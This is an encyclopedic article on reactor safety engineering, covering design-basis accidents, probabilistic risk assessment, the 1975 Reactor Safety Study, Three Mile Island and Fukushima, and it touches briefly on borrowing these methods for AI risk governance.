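# Reactor safety engineering and its use as a model for governing new technologies

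## How engineers decide whether a reactor is safe enough

Reactor safety engineering is the branch of nuclear engineering that deals with preventing accidents at nuclear reactors and limiting the harm when one happens. The accidents that matter most are too rare for engineers to estimate their likelihood by counting them, so engineers have to judge a plant by analysis before anything has gone wrong. In deterministic analysis, a regulator sets a list of accidents in advance that every design must survive. In probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), analysts estimate what can go wrong in a plant, how likely each sequence of failures is and what harm it would do. Nuclear regulators use both methods, and people have borrowed from both in spaceflight, industrial electronics, pathogen laboratories, offshore oil and, since about 2023, frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day).

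### How a reactor can harm the public

Most power reactors split uranium atoms to make heat, and water flowing through the core carries that heat away to drive a turbine. Operators can stop the splitting within seconds by dropping neutron-absorbing rods into the core. But the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive, and their decay keeps producing heat that operators cannot switch off. This decay heat begins at 6 or 7 percent of the reactor's full power, drops to a little over 1 percent after an hour and is still about half a percent after a day. In a large reactor that makes 3,000 megawatts of heat, half a percent is 15 megawatts, enough to boil off more than 20 tonnes of water an hour.

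A reactor that has shut down still needs water to cool its fuel, and most existing plants need electricity to pump it. If cooling stops for long enough, the water boils down and uncovers the fuel. The metal tubes around the fuel overheat and react with steam, which produces hydrogen, and eventually the fuel melts. Engineers call this a severe accident, meaning one that goes beyond what the designers planned for and badly damages the core.

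Even then, people outside may not be harmed, because the reactor sits inside the containment, a thick steel and concrete building designed to hold in whatever the core releases. The public is in danger if the containment fails too, either because steam pressure or burning hydrogen breaks it or because an open valve lets radioactive material bypass it. The wind can then carry radioactive iodine and caesium over towns and farmland. Engineers call the amount, type and timing of what escapes the "source term".

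### Fixed accidents that every design must survive

The United States first tried to manage this danger by keeping people away from reactors. In the late 1940s the expert committee that advised the Atomic Energy Commission, then the regulator, proposed an exclusion zone around each reactor, with a radius in miles of 0.01 times the square root of the reactor's power in kilowatts. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400*, a history published by today's regulator, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), calculates a radius of 5 miles for a 250-megawatt reactor at the Hanford weapons site. For a 3,000-megawatt plant, the formula gives 17 miles. Even the remote Hanford site was too small for the required zone, and the committee began to press for reactors to be made safe through engineering instead.

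Regulators came to rely on the design-basis accident, a hypothetical accident that the designer must show the plant can withstand, whatever its exact probability. Engineers chose accidents they judged "credible". Bartel's examples from the NRC's review plan include a major rupture in the system that holds the reactor's cooling water, the ejection of a control rod from the reactor and the stoppage of a major coolant pump. Loss of outside power also counts as credible, but a meteor strike, though possible, does not.

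The designer analyzes each accident on the list against a pass mark. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), which compares safety practice in five industries, describes the method. For a sudden break in the cooling system, the designer makes pessimistic assumptions, for instance that the plant is in its worst operating state and that the operators react late. The designer also assumes that the single worst failure of a safety system happens at the same moment. The design passes only if the remaining equipment still keeps the fuel below a fixed temperature, even if this combination of events is very unlikely.

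That extra assumed failure is the single-failure criterion, which is why plants install emergency equipment in twos and threes. Aircraft makers must similarly show that an aircraft can still climb after an engine fails at the most critical point of takeoff. The other pessimistic assumptions in the analysis provide the safety margin. A plant that survives the bad case should also withstand milder ones, including some that nobody analyzed.

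These rules reflect a broader principle called defense in depth, which means using several independent layers of protection so that no single failure leads to harm. The layers include physical barriers such as the containment, automatic systems such as emergency pumps, and human measures such as operator training and evacuation plans. The NRC's *Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulation* (1999), a white paper defining the commissioners' terms, states that safety should never be "wholly dependent on any single element" of a plant.

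In the same white paper, the NRC conceded that deterministic analysis covers what can go wrong and the consequences explicitly, but covers likelihood only tacitly, when somebody decides which accidents are credible enough to analyze. A rule that the NRC proposed in July 2026 would set numerical thresholds for that decision. The agency's independent experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reviewed the thresholds in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026). Initiating events (the disturbances that start an accident) with a frequency of at least 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year would get the traditional pessimistic analysis. For events between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, analysts would use realistic assumptions and could count on equipment without a safety rating. They could drop events below 1 in a million unless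 another regulation required their analysis. The thresholds would apply to the upper end of the uncertainty range, so analysts could not drop a poorly understood event just because the best estimate of its frequency is low. The committee found the approach workable but suggested adding limits on consequences within each band.

Deterministic analysis also assumes one accident plus one extra failure, which is too simple a picture of how things go wrong, and adding numbers to the list of accidents would not fix this. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, equipment failures and human errors compounded each other in a way that, as Touzet and colleagues point out, deterministic analysis had struggled to predict. PRA is designed to trace such combinations.

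### Risk as a list of scenarios

The definition of risk that nuclear analysts use comes from two engineers, Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. They broke the question "What is the risk?" into three. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each possible accident then becomes one line in a table, with a scenario *s*, a probability *p* and a measure of damage *x*, and the risk *R* is the whole table:

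R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick thought it misleading to shorten this to "probability times consequence". Suppose one accident kills one person every year and another kills a thousand people once in a thousand years. Multiplying gives one death a year for both, which hides the difference between them. They preferred to say "probability *and* consequence", and to draw the table as a curve showing how likely an accident is to do at least a given amount of damage.

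Kaplan and Garrick also distinguished frequency from probability. A frequency is the outcome of repeated trials, real or imagined, while a probability, in their usage, is a degree of confidence. They defined its scale with a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence you would have that a blind draw will give number 632 or lower, and the same scale can be used for an event that happens only once. In a PRA, the analyst states a frequency, such as core-damaging accidents per year, and gives a probability distribution for it that expresses how unsure the analyst is. When people complained that there was too little data to use probability, Kaplan and Garrick replied that probability is the only thing one can use when data are short.

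Kaplan and Garrick took more seriously the objection that a risk analysis can't be trusted because the list of possible accidents is endless and any analysis will leave out scenarios nobody thought of. They answered that every alternative to building a reactor would also need a risk analysis, with the same gap. That is a fair answer when the choice is between two power sources. It helps much less when a regulator wants to know whether one plant meets a fixed limit, because the missing scenarios can only make the true risk higher than the estimate.

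They also suggested adding a line to the table for all unlisted accidents and estimating its probability from the evidence, including that no such accident has happened yet. This is sensible, but the evidence is weak. If reactors run for 10,000 reactor-years without such an accident, the true frequency could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 per reactor-year, at 95 percent confidence. That is far above the frequencies PRAs usually report for listed accidents.

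### Building the assessment

The NRC's public fact sheet *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* describes the steps, which are fairly mechanical. Analysts first choose the outcome they want to avoid, usually damage to the core. They list the initiating events that could cause it, such as a broken pipe or a loss of outside power, and estimate how often each occurs. For each event they draw an event tree, which runs forward in time and branches at every safety system according to whether it works or fails. Each path through the tree is called a sequence.

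To find the chance that a system fails, analysts draw a fault tree, which runs backward from the failure to the component faults that could cause it. An "and" gate means all the faults below it must occur, and an "or" gate means any one of them is enough. The model also includes operator errors, whose probabilities depend on the operators' training, their procedures and the conditions they would be working in. The analysts then add up the frequencies of all the sequences that damage the core. They usually have a computer repeat the sum many times, drawing each input from its uncertainty range, which gives a spread of results instead of a single number.

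Here is a small example. *All the numbers are illustrative and describe no real plant.* A reactor loses outside power 0.03 times a year, or about once in 33 years. It has two diesel generators, either of which can run the cooling pumps, and each fails with probability 0.05. If both fail, there is a probability of 0.1 that nobody restores power before the core overheats. The fault tree for the generators is a single "and" gate, so the chance of losing both is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The sequence that ends in core damage then has a frequency of

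0.03 × 0.0025 × 0.1 = 0.0000075

or 7.5 in a million per year. (This also shows why it matters what a cut-off applies to. The initiating event is quite common, at 3 in 100 per year, while the full sequence is much rarer than 1 in 10,000.)

Multiplying 0.05 by itself is correct only if the generators fail independently, and real generators may not. They may share a room that floods, a tank of bad fuel or a mechanic who makes the same mistake on both. When several supposedly independent components fail for one shared reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Suppose that a tenth of generator failures have a shared cause that disables every generator at once. The probability of a shared failure is then 0.005, and each generator has a 0.045 probability of failing by itself. The chance of losing both becomes 0.005 + 0.045² ≈ 0.0070, and the frequency of core damage rises to about 21 in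 a million per year.

So a modest allowance for shared causes nearly triples the answer. It also changes what the owner should spend money on, as we can see from the example of adding a third identical generator.

| Generators | Shared causes | Chance that all fail | Core damage, per million reactor-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | None | 0.0025 | 7.5 |
| Two | One tenth of failures | 0.0070 | 21 |
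| Three | None | 0.000125 | 0.4 |
| Three | One tenth of failures | 0.0051 | 15 |

The third generator makes this accident twenty times less likely if failures are independent. If a tenth of failures have a shared cause, it reduces the risk by only a little more than a quarter. The owner would do better to move one of the existing generators to higher ground or buy a different model.

A shared cause can also disable more than the generators. A once-in-10,000-years storm surge that cut the power line, flooded both generators and blocked the roads would add 100 in a million per year, nearly five times the total for two generators with shared causes. The calculation above does not include such an event.

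Something close to this happened at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. Before 2011 the plant's owner, TEPCO, had estimated about one core-damaging accident per million reactor-years at full power. According to the National Research Council's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2014), part of a study of the accident by the US National Academies, TEPCO's analysts had looked at each reactor separately and assumed that a unit without power could draw it from its neighbor. After the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011, Units 1, 2 and 3 could not, though Unit 5 did get power from a surviving generator at Unit 6. The assessments also covered only events that start inside the plant, so they left out earthquakes and tsunamis. The arithmetic may well have been right for the accidents the analysts included, but a core damage frequency covers only those accidents, and a reader who doesn't know which ones they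 are can't tell how far to rely on the number.

### From the core to the countryside

Analysts divide a full PRA into three levels that follow the course of an accident. Level 1 estimates the core damage frequency, which is the estimated number of core-damaging accidents per reactor per year. Level 2 starts with a damaged core and assesses whether the containment holds and, if it does not, how much radioactive material escapes and when. Level 3 estimates the injuries, deaths and economic losses that this material would cause off site. The Reactor Safety Study, which the NRC published in 1975, was the first PRA to cover all three levels.

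Suppose the containment in this example fails early in one of every ten core-damaging accidents. The Level 1 figure of 21 in a million then becomes about 2 in a million at Level 2. The NRC has a separate measure for such cases, the large early release frequency, which covers large releases that happen before people nearby have had time to evacuate. The Level 3 result depends on factors such as the wind direction on the day of the accident.

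According to the NRC, uncertainty grows with each level. It is relatively small at Level 1, because engineers understand the plant's systems well, and largest at Level 3. After Fukushima, that ranking needs qualifying, because a Level 1 assessment is precise only about the events that analysts included. In 2014 the National Research Council found that most US plants had a Level 1 assessment with some elements of Level 2, and that the few Level 3 studies were generally out of date.

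### Risk-informed and risk-based decisions

A regulator making a risk-based decision relies on the risk estimate alone, while one making a risk-informed decision weighs it together with fixed requirements such as safety margins and defense in depth. People confuse the two terms, and the NRC notes in its own definitions that "risk-based" is often the wrong word for what it does. In the 1999 white paper, the NRC declined to endorse risk-based regulation of reactors because of uncertainties in PRA, such as completeness (the problem of unlisted scenarios).

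Risk-based and risk-informed regulators can reach different decisions about the illustrative plant. Suppose its owner improves the power line so much that the chance of not restoring power in time falls from 0.1 to 0.01, and then asks to remove one of the two generators. The new frequency is 0.03 × 0.05 × 0.01, or 15 in a million per year. This is lower than the 21 in a million the plant had before, so a risk-based regulator would approve. A risk-informed regulator would probably refuse, because one failed generator would now leave the plant with no power of its own. The refusal looks wasteful if the 0.01 is right, which depends on how well anybody can predict repairs after a storm worse than any on record.

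The NRC's 2026 proposal takes this mixed approach. As the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards describes it, a plant owner could use PRA results to justify a change to the plant if the change added less than 1 in 2 million per year to the core damage frequency and the total stayed below 1 in 10,000 per year. Whatever the PRA results, the owner would still have to keep adequate defense in depth and sufficient margins.

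People have long argued about how much weight the fixed requirements deserve, and the committee has warned against giving them too much or too little. In 1999, its members complained in the NRC's *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System* that "arbitrary appeals to defense in depth" could keep useful risk information out of decisions, but they acknowledged that the principle makes up for weaknesses in risk analysis. In 2026, when the NRC was set on removing prescriptive rules, the committee cautioned that this effort could introduce new safety vulnerabilities.

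### Regulations, standards and guidance

Plant owners receive these methods through three kinds of document, and the differences between the documents matter a good deal when another industry copies one.

Regulations are legally binding and can be prescriptive or performance-based. A prescriptive regulation specifies the equipment or procedure the owner must have, while a performance-based one specifies a measurable result and lets the owner choose how to achieve it. In the NRC's example, an inspector using the performance-based approach checks whether a pump can do its job before checking whether the mechanic was trained.

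A consensus standard is a technical document agreed on under open procedures by a balanced committee, usually of engineers from across an industry. It is binding only when a law, a regulator or a contract adopts it. For example, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers publishes IEEE 603, a standard for the power, instrument and control systems that keep reactors safe. The NRC has proposed to incorporate the 2018 edition into its regulations by reference, which would make it binding. A regulator that adopts a standard can still allow exceptions. Under the July 2026 proposal, plant owners could ask to use alternatives to more of the requirements in the NRC's "Codes and standards" rule than they can now, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026).

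Guidance is the regulator's advice on how to satisfy a regulation. An applicant may take another route but then has to persuade the staff that it is as good. In the autumn of 2026 the NRC issued both a regulation and guidance on reactor designs that the Department of Energy or the military had already authorized as demonstrations. The regulation, a final rule, gave applicants a new legal means of using those authorizations to demonstrate a design's safety functions. The accompanying staff guidance directs applicants to the relevant requirements, but they don't have to use it, according to Headwaters Wire's *NRC issues guidance on licensing reactor designs DOE or DOW previously authorized* (2026).

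### What "transfer" can mean

When somebody proposes to run another technology "like nuclear power", the proposal could mean several things, and they succeed or fail for different reasons.

The simplest way to borrow from another field is to copy a technique. Nuclear engineers did this themselves. Bartel recounts that they became interested in fault trees after engineers had used them in the Minuteman missile program. Copying a technique requires no new law, but it does require people who can use it and a system that suits it. Fault trees suit a system if engineers can list its parts and measure, or at least guess, how often each part fails.

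Others want to copy a numerical target, such as a maximum frequency of serious accidents. People can easily transfer such a number to another technology and misapply it. "Core damage" describes a particular event in a particular kind of machine, and NRC staff already expect to consider other measures for reactors that do not use ordinary water as a coolant. Fixed requirements are also easy to misapply. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards doubts that complying with the existing rules automatically gives a novel reactor adequate defense in depth, because those rules were designed around the weak points of large water-cooled plants.

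Copying an institution, such as a licensing agency, a standing committee of independent experts or a corps of inspectors, is a bigger undertaking because the institution needs money, legal powers and staff who understand the technology. Touzet and colleagues outline a version for AI in which developers model the risks of their own systems, independent experts audit the risk models, and regulators compare the results with risk thresholds. These thresholds are levels of risk, set in advance, above which an activity may not go ahead without further safeguards. The plan combines an institution with a target and a technique, so it could fail at any of the three.

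The last possibility is to copy the duty to prove safety. A reactor's builder must satisfy the regulator before the plant runs, whereas companies in most industries may sell a product until someone shows that it is dangerous. A legislature could impose this duty without mentioning PRA. A technique can also spread without the duty. The National Research Council found in 2014 that every existing US nuclear plant had a PRA, although no rule required one.

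## The Reactor Safety Study of 1975

The Reactor Safety Study, which engineers usually call by its report number, WASH-1400, was the first full probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). It produced the first estimate of the probability of a reactor disaster that others took seriously. Engineers had wanted such an estimate for some 25 years. The Atomic Energy Commission, which paid for the study, mostly hoped it would reassure the public. It did not, but the people who worked on it learned surprising things about reactors.

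### Consequences without probabilities

In 1957 Congress was preparing a law on compensation for nuclear accidents and wanted to know how bad an accident could be. Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated an upper limit in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, known as WASH-740. The analysts assumed that a cooling pipe broke in a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat, and that the emergency cooling and the containment both failed. They estimated that this would cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage, according to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* by NRC historian Wellock (2021). The Commission also polled experts on the likelihood of such an accident and arrived at roughly 1 in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure. According to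 Bartel, some of the experts refused to give a number because doing so would suggest that it could be known.

In 1964 Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked for an update, hoping that newer safety systems would lead to better results. But because reactors had become larger, the worst case rose to 45,000 deaths and $17 billion in damage, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*. The Commission hired a contractor to estimate the probability of such an accident. From the short operating record, the contractor could show only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of reactor operation, which would allow two a year in a future fleet of 1,000 reactors. A second estimate, based partly on judgment, ranged from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 quadrillion. The regulatory staff considered the estimates useless, and the Commission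 did not publish the update.

General Electric had already tried and failed to estimate the probability of a reactor disaster. It ran the Hanford weapons reactors, and in 1950 the Commission's safety advisers told it they would stop worrying if somebody could show that a disaster there was a one-in-a-million event. In 1953 the company's statistics director at Hanford proposed treating a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, estimating the probability of each link and combining them, which is essentially what a PRA does. Eight months later the company realized that it could not get realistic answers. Its staff had trouble imagining all the possible chains, and their failure records did not suit the statistical method. Bartel also reports that the company's statisticians understood too little about reactors, and its engineers too little about statistics. General Electric kept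 collecting data on components but admitted in 1964 that it still had no working model.

### Fault trees arrive from the missile program

What General Electric lacked was a systematic way to draw the chains. Engineers at Bell Labs devised one in 1962 for the Minuteman missile, by combining decision trees with Boolean algebra, the mathematics of "and" and "or". The first transfer in this history was therefore into nuclear power. Nuclear engineers soon drew fault trees for satellite reactors, for Hanford and for civilian plants. They used them only to compare one design with another, because they had too little data to trust the totals. (NASA, which had also tried fault trees, was backing away from them at about this time.)

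Until 1966, regulators counted on the containment to hold in the radioactivity, whatever happened to the core. That year, experts reviewing two large new plants realized that a molten core might melt through the reactor vessel and breach the containment as well. This gave regulators a reason to care about probabilities. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later recalled that defenders of reactors could no longer call a disaster impossible and had to argue instead that it was improbable enough.

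The Commission's staff and General Electric disagreed about the chance that the control rods would fail to stop the reactor after a routine disturbance. The staff estimated that the shutdown system would fail about once in every 1,000 times it was needed, while General Electric put the chance at about 1 in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the Commission, called the company's figures "fake probabilities". E. P. Epler, a consultant who also favored 1 in 1,000, had allowed for common-cause failures, such as a manufacturing defect that had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor.

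The Commission undertook the study under political pressure. In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel asked to see its unpublished update of WASH-740, and the Commission refused but promised him a new study. The Environmental Protection Agency then pressed the Commission for something better than judgment to support its claim that the worst accidents were not credible. As Wellock tells it, the Commission's general manager hoped a new study would "bury" WASH-740, while Commissioner James Ramey feared another embarrassment. "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it," Ramey said. He dropped his opposition in May 1973, when the study's director offered a rough estimate of 1 in a million for a core melt with serious health effects. The director had done very little fault-tree work by then, so the estimate mostly repeated the earlier guess.

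### How the study worked

Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the study part-time for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Saul Levine of the AEC staff ran the project from day to day. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), the work took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. Boeing supplied fault-tree analysts, and several national laboratories contributed staff. The NRC inherited the project when it replaced the AEC as regulator in January 1975.

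Rasmussen's team analyzed two plants, the largest of each main type then about to start up. Surry Unit 1 in Virginia is a pressurized-water reactor, in which high pressure keeps the cooling water liquid and water in a second circuit turns to steam. Peach Bottom Unit 2 in Pennsylvania is a boiling-water reactor, which makes steam in the reactor itself.

The team had planned to rely on fault trees but found them poorly suited to accidents in which several safety systems affect one another. They used event trees to lay out thousands of possible accident paths and kept fault trees for the individual systems. Combining the two was the study's main innovation. The inputs were failure rates for parts such as pumps and valves, drawn from nuclear plants and other industries, and estimates of how often operators and maintenance crews make mistakes. The team argued that imprecise data mattered less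 here than in ordinary reliability work, because an answer wrong by a factor of ten can still be useful when the probabilities are so small. Where records existed for a whole system, the team compared its estimates with those records and reported a close match.

The Reactor Safety Study estimated the harm from reactor accidents by running 140,000 combinations of release size, weather and exposed population through a computer. It largely left out sabotage because the team could find no convincing way to estimate its probability.

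### What surprised the engineers

| Outcome | Estimated chance per reactor per year |
|---|---|
| Core melt | 1 in 20,000 |
| 10 or more early deaths | 1 in 3 million |
| 100 or more early deaths | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more early deaths | 1 in 100 million |
| 3,300 early deaths (the largest number calculated) | about 1 in 1 billion |

The Reactor Safety Study estimated the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. This was a shock, because it was 50 times higher than the "one in a million" that experts had been repeating since the 1950s. With the 100 reactors that the team expected by about 1980, it meant a 1-in-200 chance of a core melt somewhere in the United States each year.

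The rest of the table was better news than people had expected. By these figures, only about one core melt in 150 would cause ten or more "early" deaths, meaning deaths within about a year of the accident. The most likely core melt would kill nobody outside the plant and cause less than $1 million in property damage. Rasmussen's team concluded that engineers had been wrong to assume either that a core melt was almost impossible or that it would always be catastrophic.

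The causes were also unexpected, because designers and regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, the classic design-basis accident. *Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (Erdmann, Fullwood and colleagues, 1977), a review for the electricity industry's research institute, noted that the team had found a core melt from this cause to be ten times less likely than one from all other causes. Small leaks, routine disturbances, human error and common-cause failures mattered more. The team also identified a route, missed by the older methods, by which radioactive material could bypass the containment entirely.

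### The summary and its critics

The Reactor Safety Study had thousands of pages of appendices, but most readers read only the executive summary. The summary compared 100 reactors with other hazards and concluded that accidents such as fires, explosions and plane crashes were about 10,000 times more likely than the reactors to kill large numbers of people. It also concluded that the reactors were no more likely to kill 1,000 people than a meteor striking a US population center. Dixy Lee Ray, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, had already told Congress in 1974 that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind twice at poker.

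Critics objected that the probabilities of poker hands and plane crashes are well known, while those of core melts were very uncertain. The comparison also counted only early deaths. According to another table in the same summary, an accident with a chance of 1 in a million per reactor per year would at first cause about 170 fatal cancers a year. Most of the cancers would appear over a few decades, and the total could reach several thousand deaths. At the same probability, there would be fewer than ten early deaths. The Reactor Safety Study explained that it had no figures for delayed deaths from the other hazards. That was a reasonable statistical reason for leaving delayed deaths out, but the omission removed most of the reactor deaths from the comparison.

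Revisions to the 1974 draft suggested that the study's numbers were less certain than they looked. About 90 organizations and individuals commented on the draft, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975) lists the resulting changes. The core-melt estimate fell only slightly, from 6 to 5 in 100,000, but the average number of delayed cancers rose about sevenfold, mainly because the team had used a wrong value for how long caesium stays in the environment. That increase exceeded the draft's stated margin of error for consequences, which was a factor of three.

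In March 1975, between the draft and the final report, a fire burned for seven hours at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama and damaged more than 600 cables important to safety. The draft contained no numerical estimate for such a fire. The team added one and concluded that it made no significant difference to the total.

Congressman Morris Udall complained that the study gave a misleading impression of certainty, and in 1977 the NRC appointed seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low. It could be too high because the study team had used pessimistic assumptions of the kind regulators like and had given no credit for operators who improvise, as the crew at Browns Ferry did. It could be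 too low because the team had handled common-cause failures inadequately and might have missed whole accident sequences. The reviewers were certain only that the error bands, which the team had put at a factor of five for probabilities, were too narrow. In an interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right but that there was no way to measure whether they were.

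Lewis and colleagues also criticized the report's statistics, its peer review and the difficulty of tracing calculations through it. They were not convinced that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the team had concluded. Erdmann and colleagues had found that the team counted some accidents at 122 percent of their probability. To allow for uncertainty about the size of a release, the team had copied part of each accident's probability into neighboring size categories without subtracting it from the original one.

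Even so, Lewis and colleagues judged the method sound and urged the NRC to use it more. They wanted people to stop using the executive summary, which they called a poor description of the report. The NRC agreed, and in a January 1979 policy statement the commissioners withdrew any past endorsement of the summary. They also said they did not regard the estimate of overall accident risk as reliable, though they still supported wider use of PRA. Stephen Lewis (1979), an agency lawyer and not the Lewis who led the review, later circulated the statement in a licensing case. Newspapers reported the statement as a repudiation of the whole study.

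The NRC had made little use of the study in any case. A staff survey found only three uses in licensing and safety reviews that needed reconsideration. Lewis and colleagues had complained that the agency's research and regulation did not reflect what the study had found about small leaks, routine disturbances and human error. Less than ten weeks after the policy statement, all three contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

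### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island Unit 2 stopped after a fault in a water-filtering system. The steam generators carry heat away from the reactor's own cooling circuit, so the reactor began to overheat. It shut down automatically, as it should have, but its fuel continued to produce decay heat. Unauthorized maintenance work had left the backup pumps unable to deliver water to the steam generators, and the operators didn't notice at first.

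Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling circuit, and a relief valve opened to let out steam. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open while the control panel indicated that it had closed. Nobody in the control room knew that cooling water was escaping through this small opening.

Emergency pumps started automatically to replace the water. But steam was forming in the circuit and pushing water up into the tank where the operators measured the level. The gauge showed the tank filling, so the operators concluded that the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency flow. Soon after 5 a.m. they began to shut down the main coolant pumps too, because steam was making them vibrate. The water boiled down until it no longer covered the fuel, and part of the core melted. The valve had been open for more than two hours before somebody realized and closed off the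 line.

The melted fuel stayed inside the reactor vessel. Some radioactive gas got out, but people nearby received no significant dose.

Rasmussen's team had not predicted the sequence of events at Three Mile Island. They had analyzed a plant from a different manufacturer, with different steam generators, and had no scenario in which operators misread a gauge and turned off pumps they needed. They did identify the type of accident, a small leak made worse by human error. They had also expected the containment to prevent serious harm in most core melts, as it did in this one. An engineer who had taken the study seriously in 1975 would have spent less time on large pipe breaks and more on stuck valves, confusing instruments and operator training. After the accident, the industry created its own body to inspect plants, and both the industry and the NRC expanded their work on PRA.

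### Counting the core melts

The accident at Three Mile Island suggests that the study's estimate of 1 core melt in 20,000 reactor-years was probably too low, at least for the plants of that time, but a single accident is weak evidence. When the study came out, US plants had run for some 200 reactor-years without a core melt, which ruled out only rates above about 1 in 67, at 95 percent confidence. By March 1979, with about 60 plants running, the total had reached perhaps 440 reactor-years. If the estimate was right, the chance of a core melt by then was 440 ÷ 20,000, or about 2 percent. At a rate of 1 in 4,000, the top of the study's error band, the chance was about 10 percent.

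Today there is more experience to count, and the answer depends on what one counts. *The reactor-years below are round figures.*

| Reactors and events counted | Core melts | Reactor-years | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US water-cooled plants | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| US water-cooled plants since Three Mile Island | 0 | 4,500 | below 1 in 1,500 (95 percent confidence) |
| World, counting accidents | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 |
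| World, counting reactors | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| World, adding three partial melts | 8 | 20,000 | 1 in 2,500 |

The three accidents are Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, where three reactors melted. The partial melts in the last row happened at Fermi 1 in Michigan in 1966 and at two gas-cooled reactors at Saint-Laurent in France, in 1969 and 1980. An analyst can get a lower rate by leaving out reactors unlike today's, or a higher one by adding prototypes and military reactors.

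If the true rate were 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, we would expect one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. The chance of three or more would be about 8 percent, and the chance of five or more about 0.4 percent. The 0.4 percent figure assumes that the melts are independent, but one tsunami caused all three at Fukushima. Erdmann and colleagues pointed out in 1977 that Rasmussen's team had not specifically considered sites with several reactors, where one outside event could strike them all.

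The Reactor Safety Study covered two American plants and no reactor like Chernobyl's. It also warned against applying its results beyond 100 reactors and about five years, but this was because the team expected later plants to be safer, which would make the estimate too high. The US record of 1 in 5,000 is within the study's error band, close to the top.

The US operating record fits less well with what some in the industry believed. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the study's average estimate was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too small. If the first claim were right, the chance of even one core melt in all 5,000 US reactor-years would be less than 1 in 20. The claim about the error bars has held up better.

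### Can anyone know such a number?

Some critics think more data and better statistics would not solve the problem. The sociologist Charles Perrow studied Three Mile Island and argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents like it are inevitable in certain systems. In a reactor, many parts interact in ways that designers did not intend and operators cannot see, and trouble spreads faster than people can understand it. Small failures that are harmless separately will eventually combine into something nobody foresaw. Adding safety devices may not help much, because each one brings new interactions. If Perrow is right, a list of accident scenarios will always lack some of the important ones.

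John Downer, who studies how engineers and regulators establish that technologies are reliable, argues that every reliability calculation depends on beliefs about how materials behave, which tests resemble real conditions and which failures are independent. Some of these beliefs will be wrong even though competent engineers had good reasons for them, and an analysis built on the same beliefs can't reveal the mistake. In his view, we can trust the figures for airliners because similar aircraft have flown an enormous number of hours and engineers have learned from many crashes, but reactors have no comparable record. He also thinks the calculated figures do harm, because governments use them to treat meltdowns as too unlikely to plan for.

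This matters a great deal when the estimate is very low. The antinuclear campaign group WISE International reports on its page *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments* that the manufacturer Areva estimated one core-damage accident per 1.6 million years for each of its EPR reactors. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the analysts missed something that makes the true rate 1 in 10,000 per year. That possibility alone contributes 0.01 × 1/10,000, or 1 in a million per year, which is more than the published estimate. To defend its figure, Areva would have to be much more than 99 percent sure that its analysis was complete.

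George Apostolakis, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who also sat on the NRC's advisory committee, replied to criticisms of this general kind in *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (2003), though without naming Perrow or Downer. Apostolakis accepted that nobody can find these probabilities by dividing failures by trials, because systems this reliable fail too rarely. But the uncertainty exists whether or not anybody does an analysis, and regulators have to make decisions anyway. Apostolakis argued that they decide better with a peer-reviewed estimate than without one, as long as they keep the traditional safety requirements and never rely on the number alone. The analysis is meant to find out how a plant can fail and which failures matter most. Before 1975, experts without a PRA had been wrong about both the likelihood and the consequences of a core melt.

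This is a good defense of what Rasmussen's team did best, and Three Mile Island supports it, but it is a weaker defense of the totals. Apostolakis conceded that the analyses of 2003 still did not handle well the case of operators who make an accident worse by doing the wrong thing, as happened at Three Mile Island. They also left out the effects of a poor safety culture and treated design errors badly or not at all. Frank von Hippel, a physicist in the Lewis group, had dissented on this point in 1978, doubting that analysts could ever use the method to show with high confidence that the risk of a core melt was well below the limit set by experience. Apostolakis wrote that experienced analysts grow more suspicious as the reported probabilities get lower, and such suspicion is sensible for an estimate of one accident in 1.6 million years.

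## Computer simulation of severe reactor accidents

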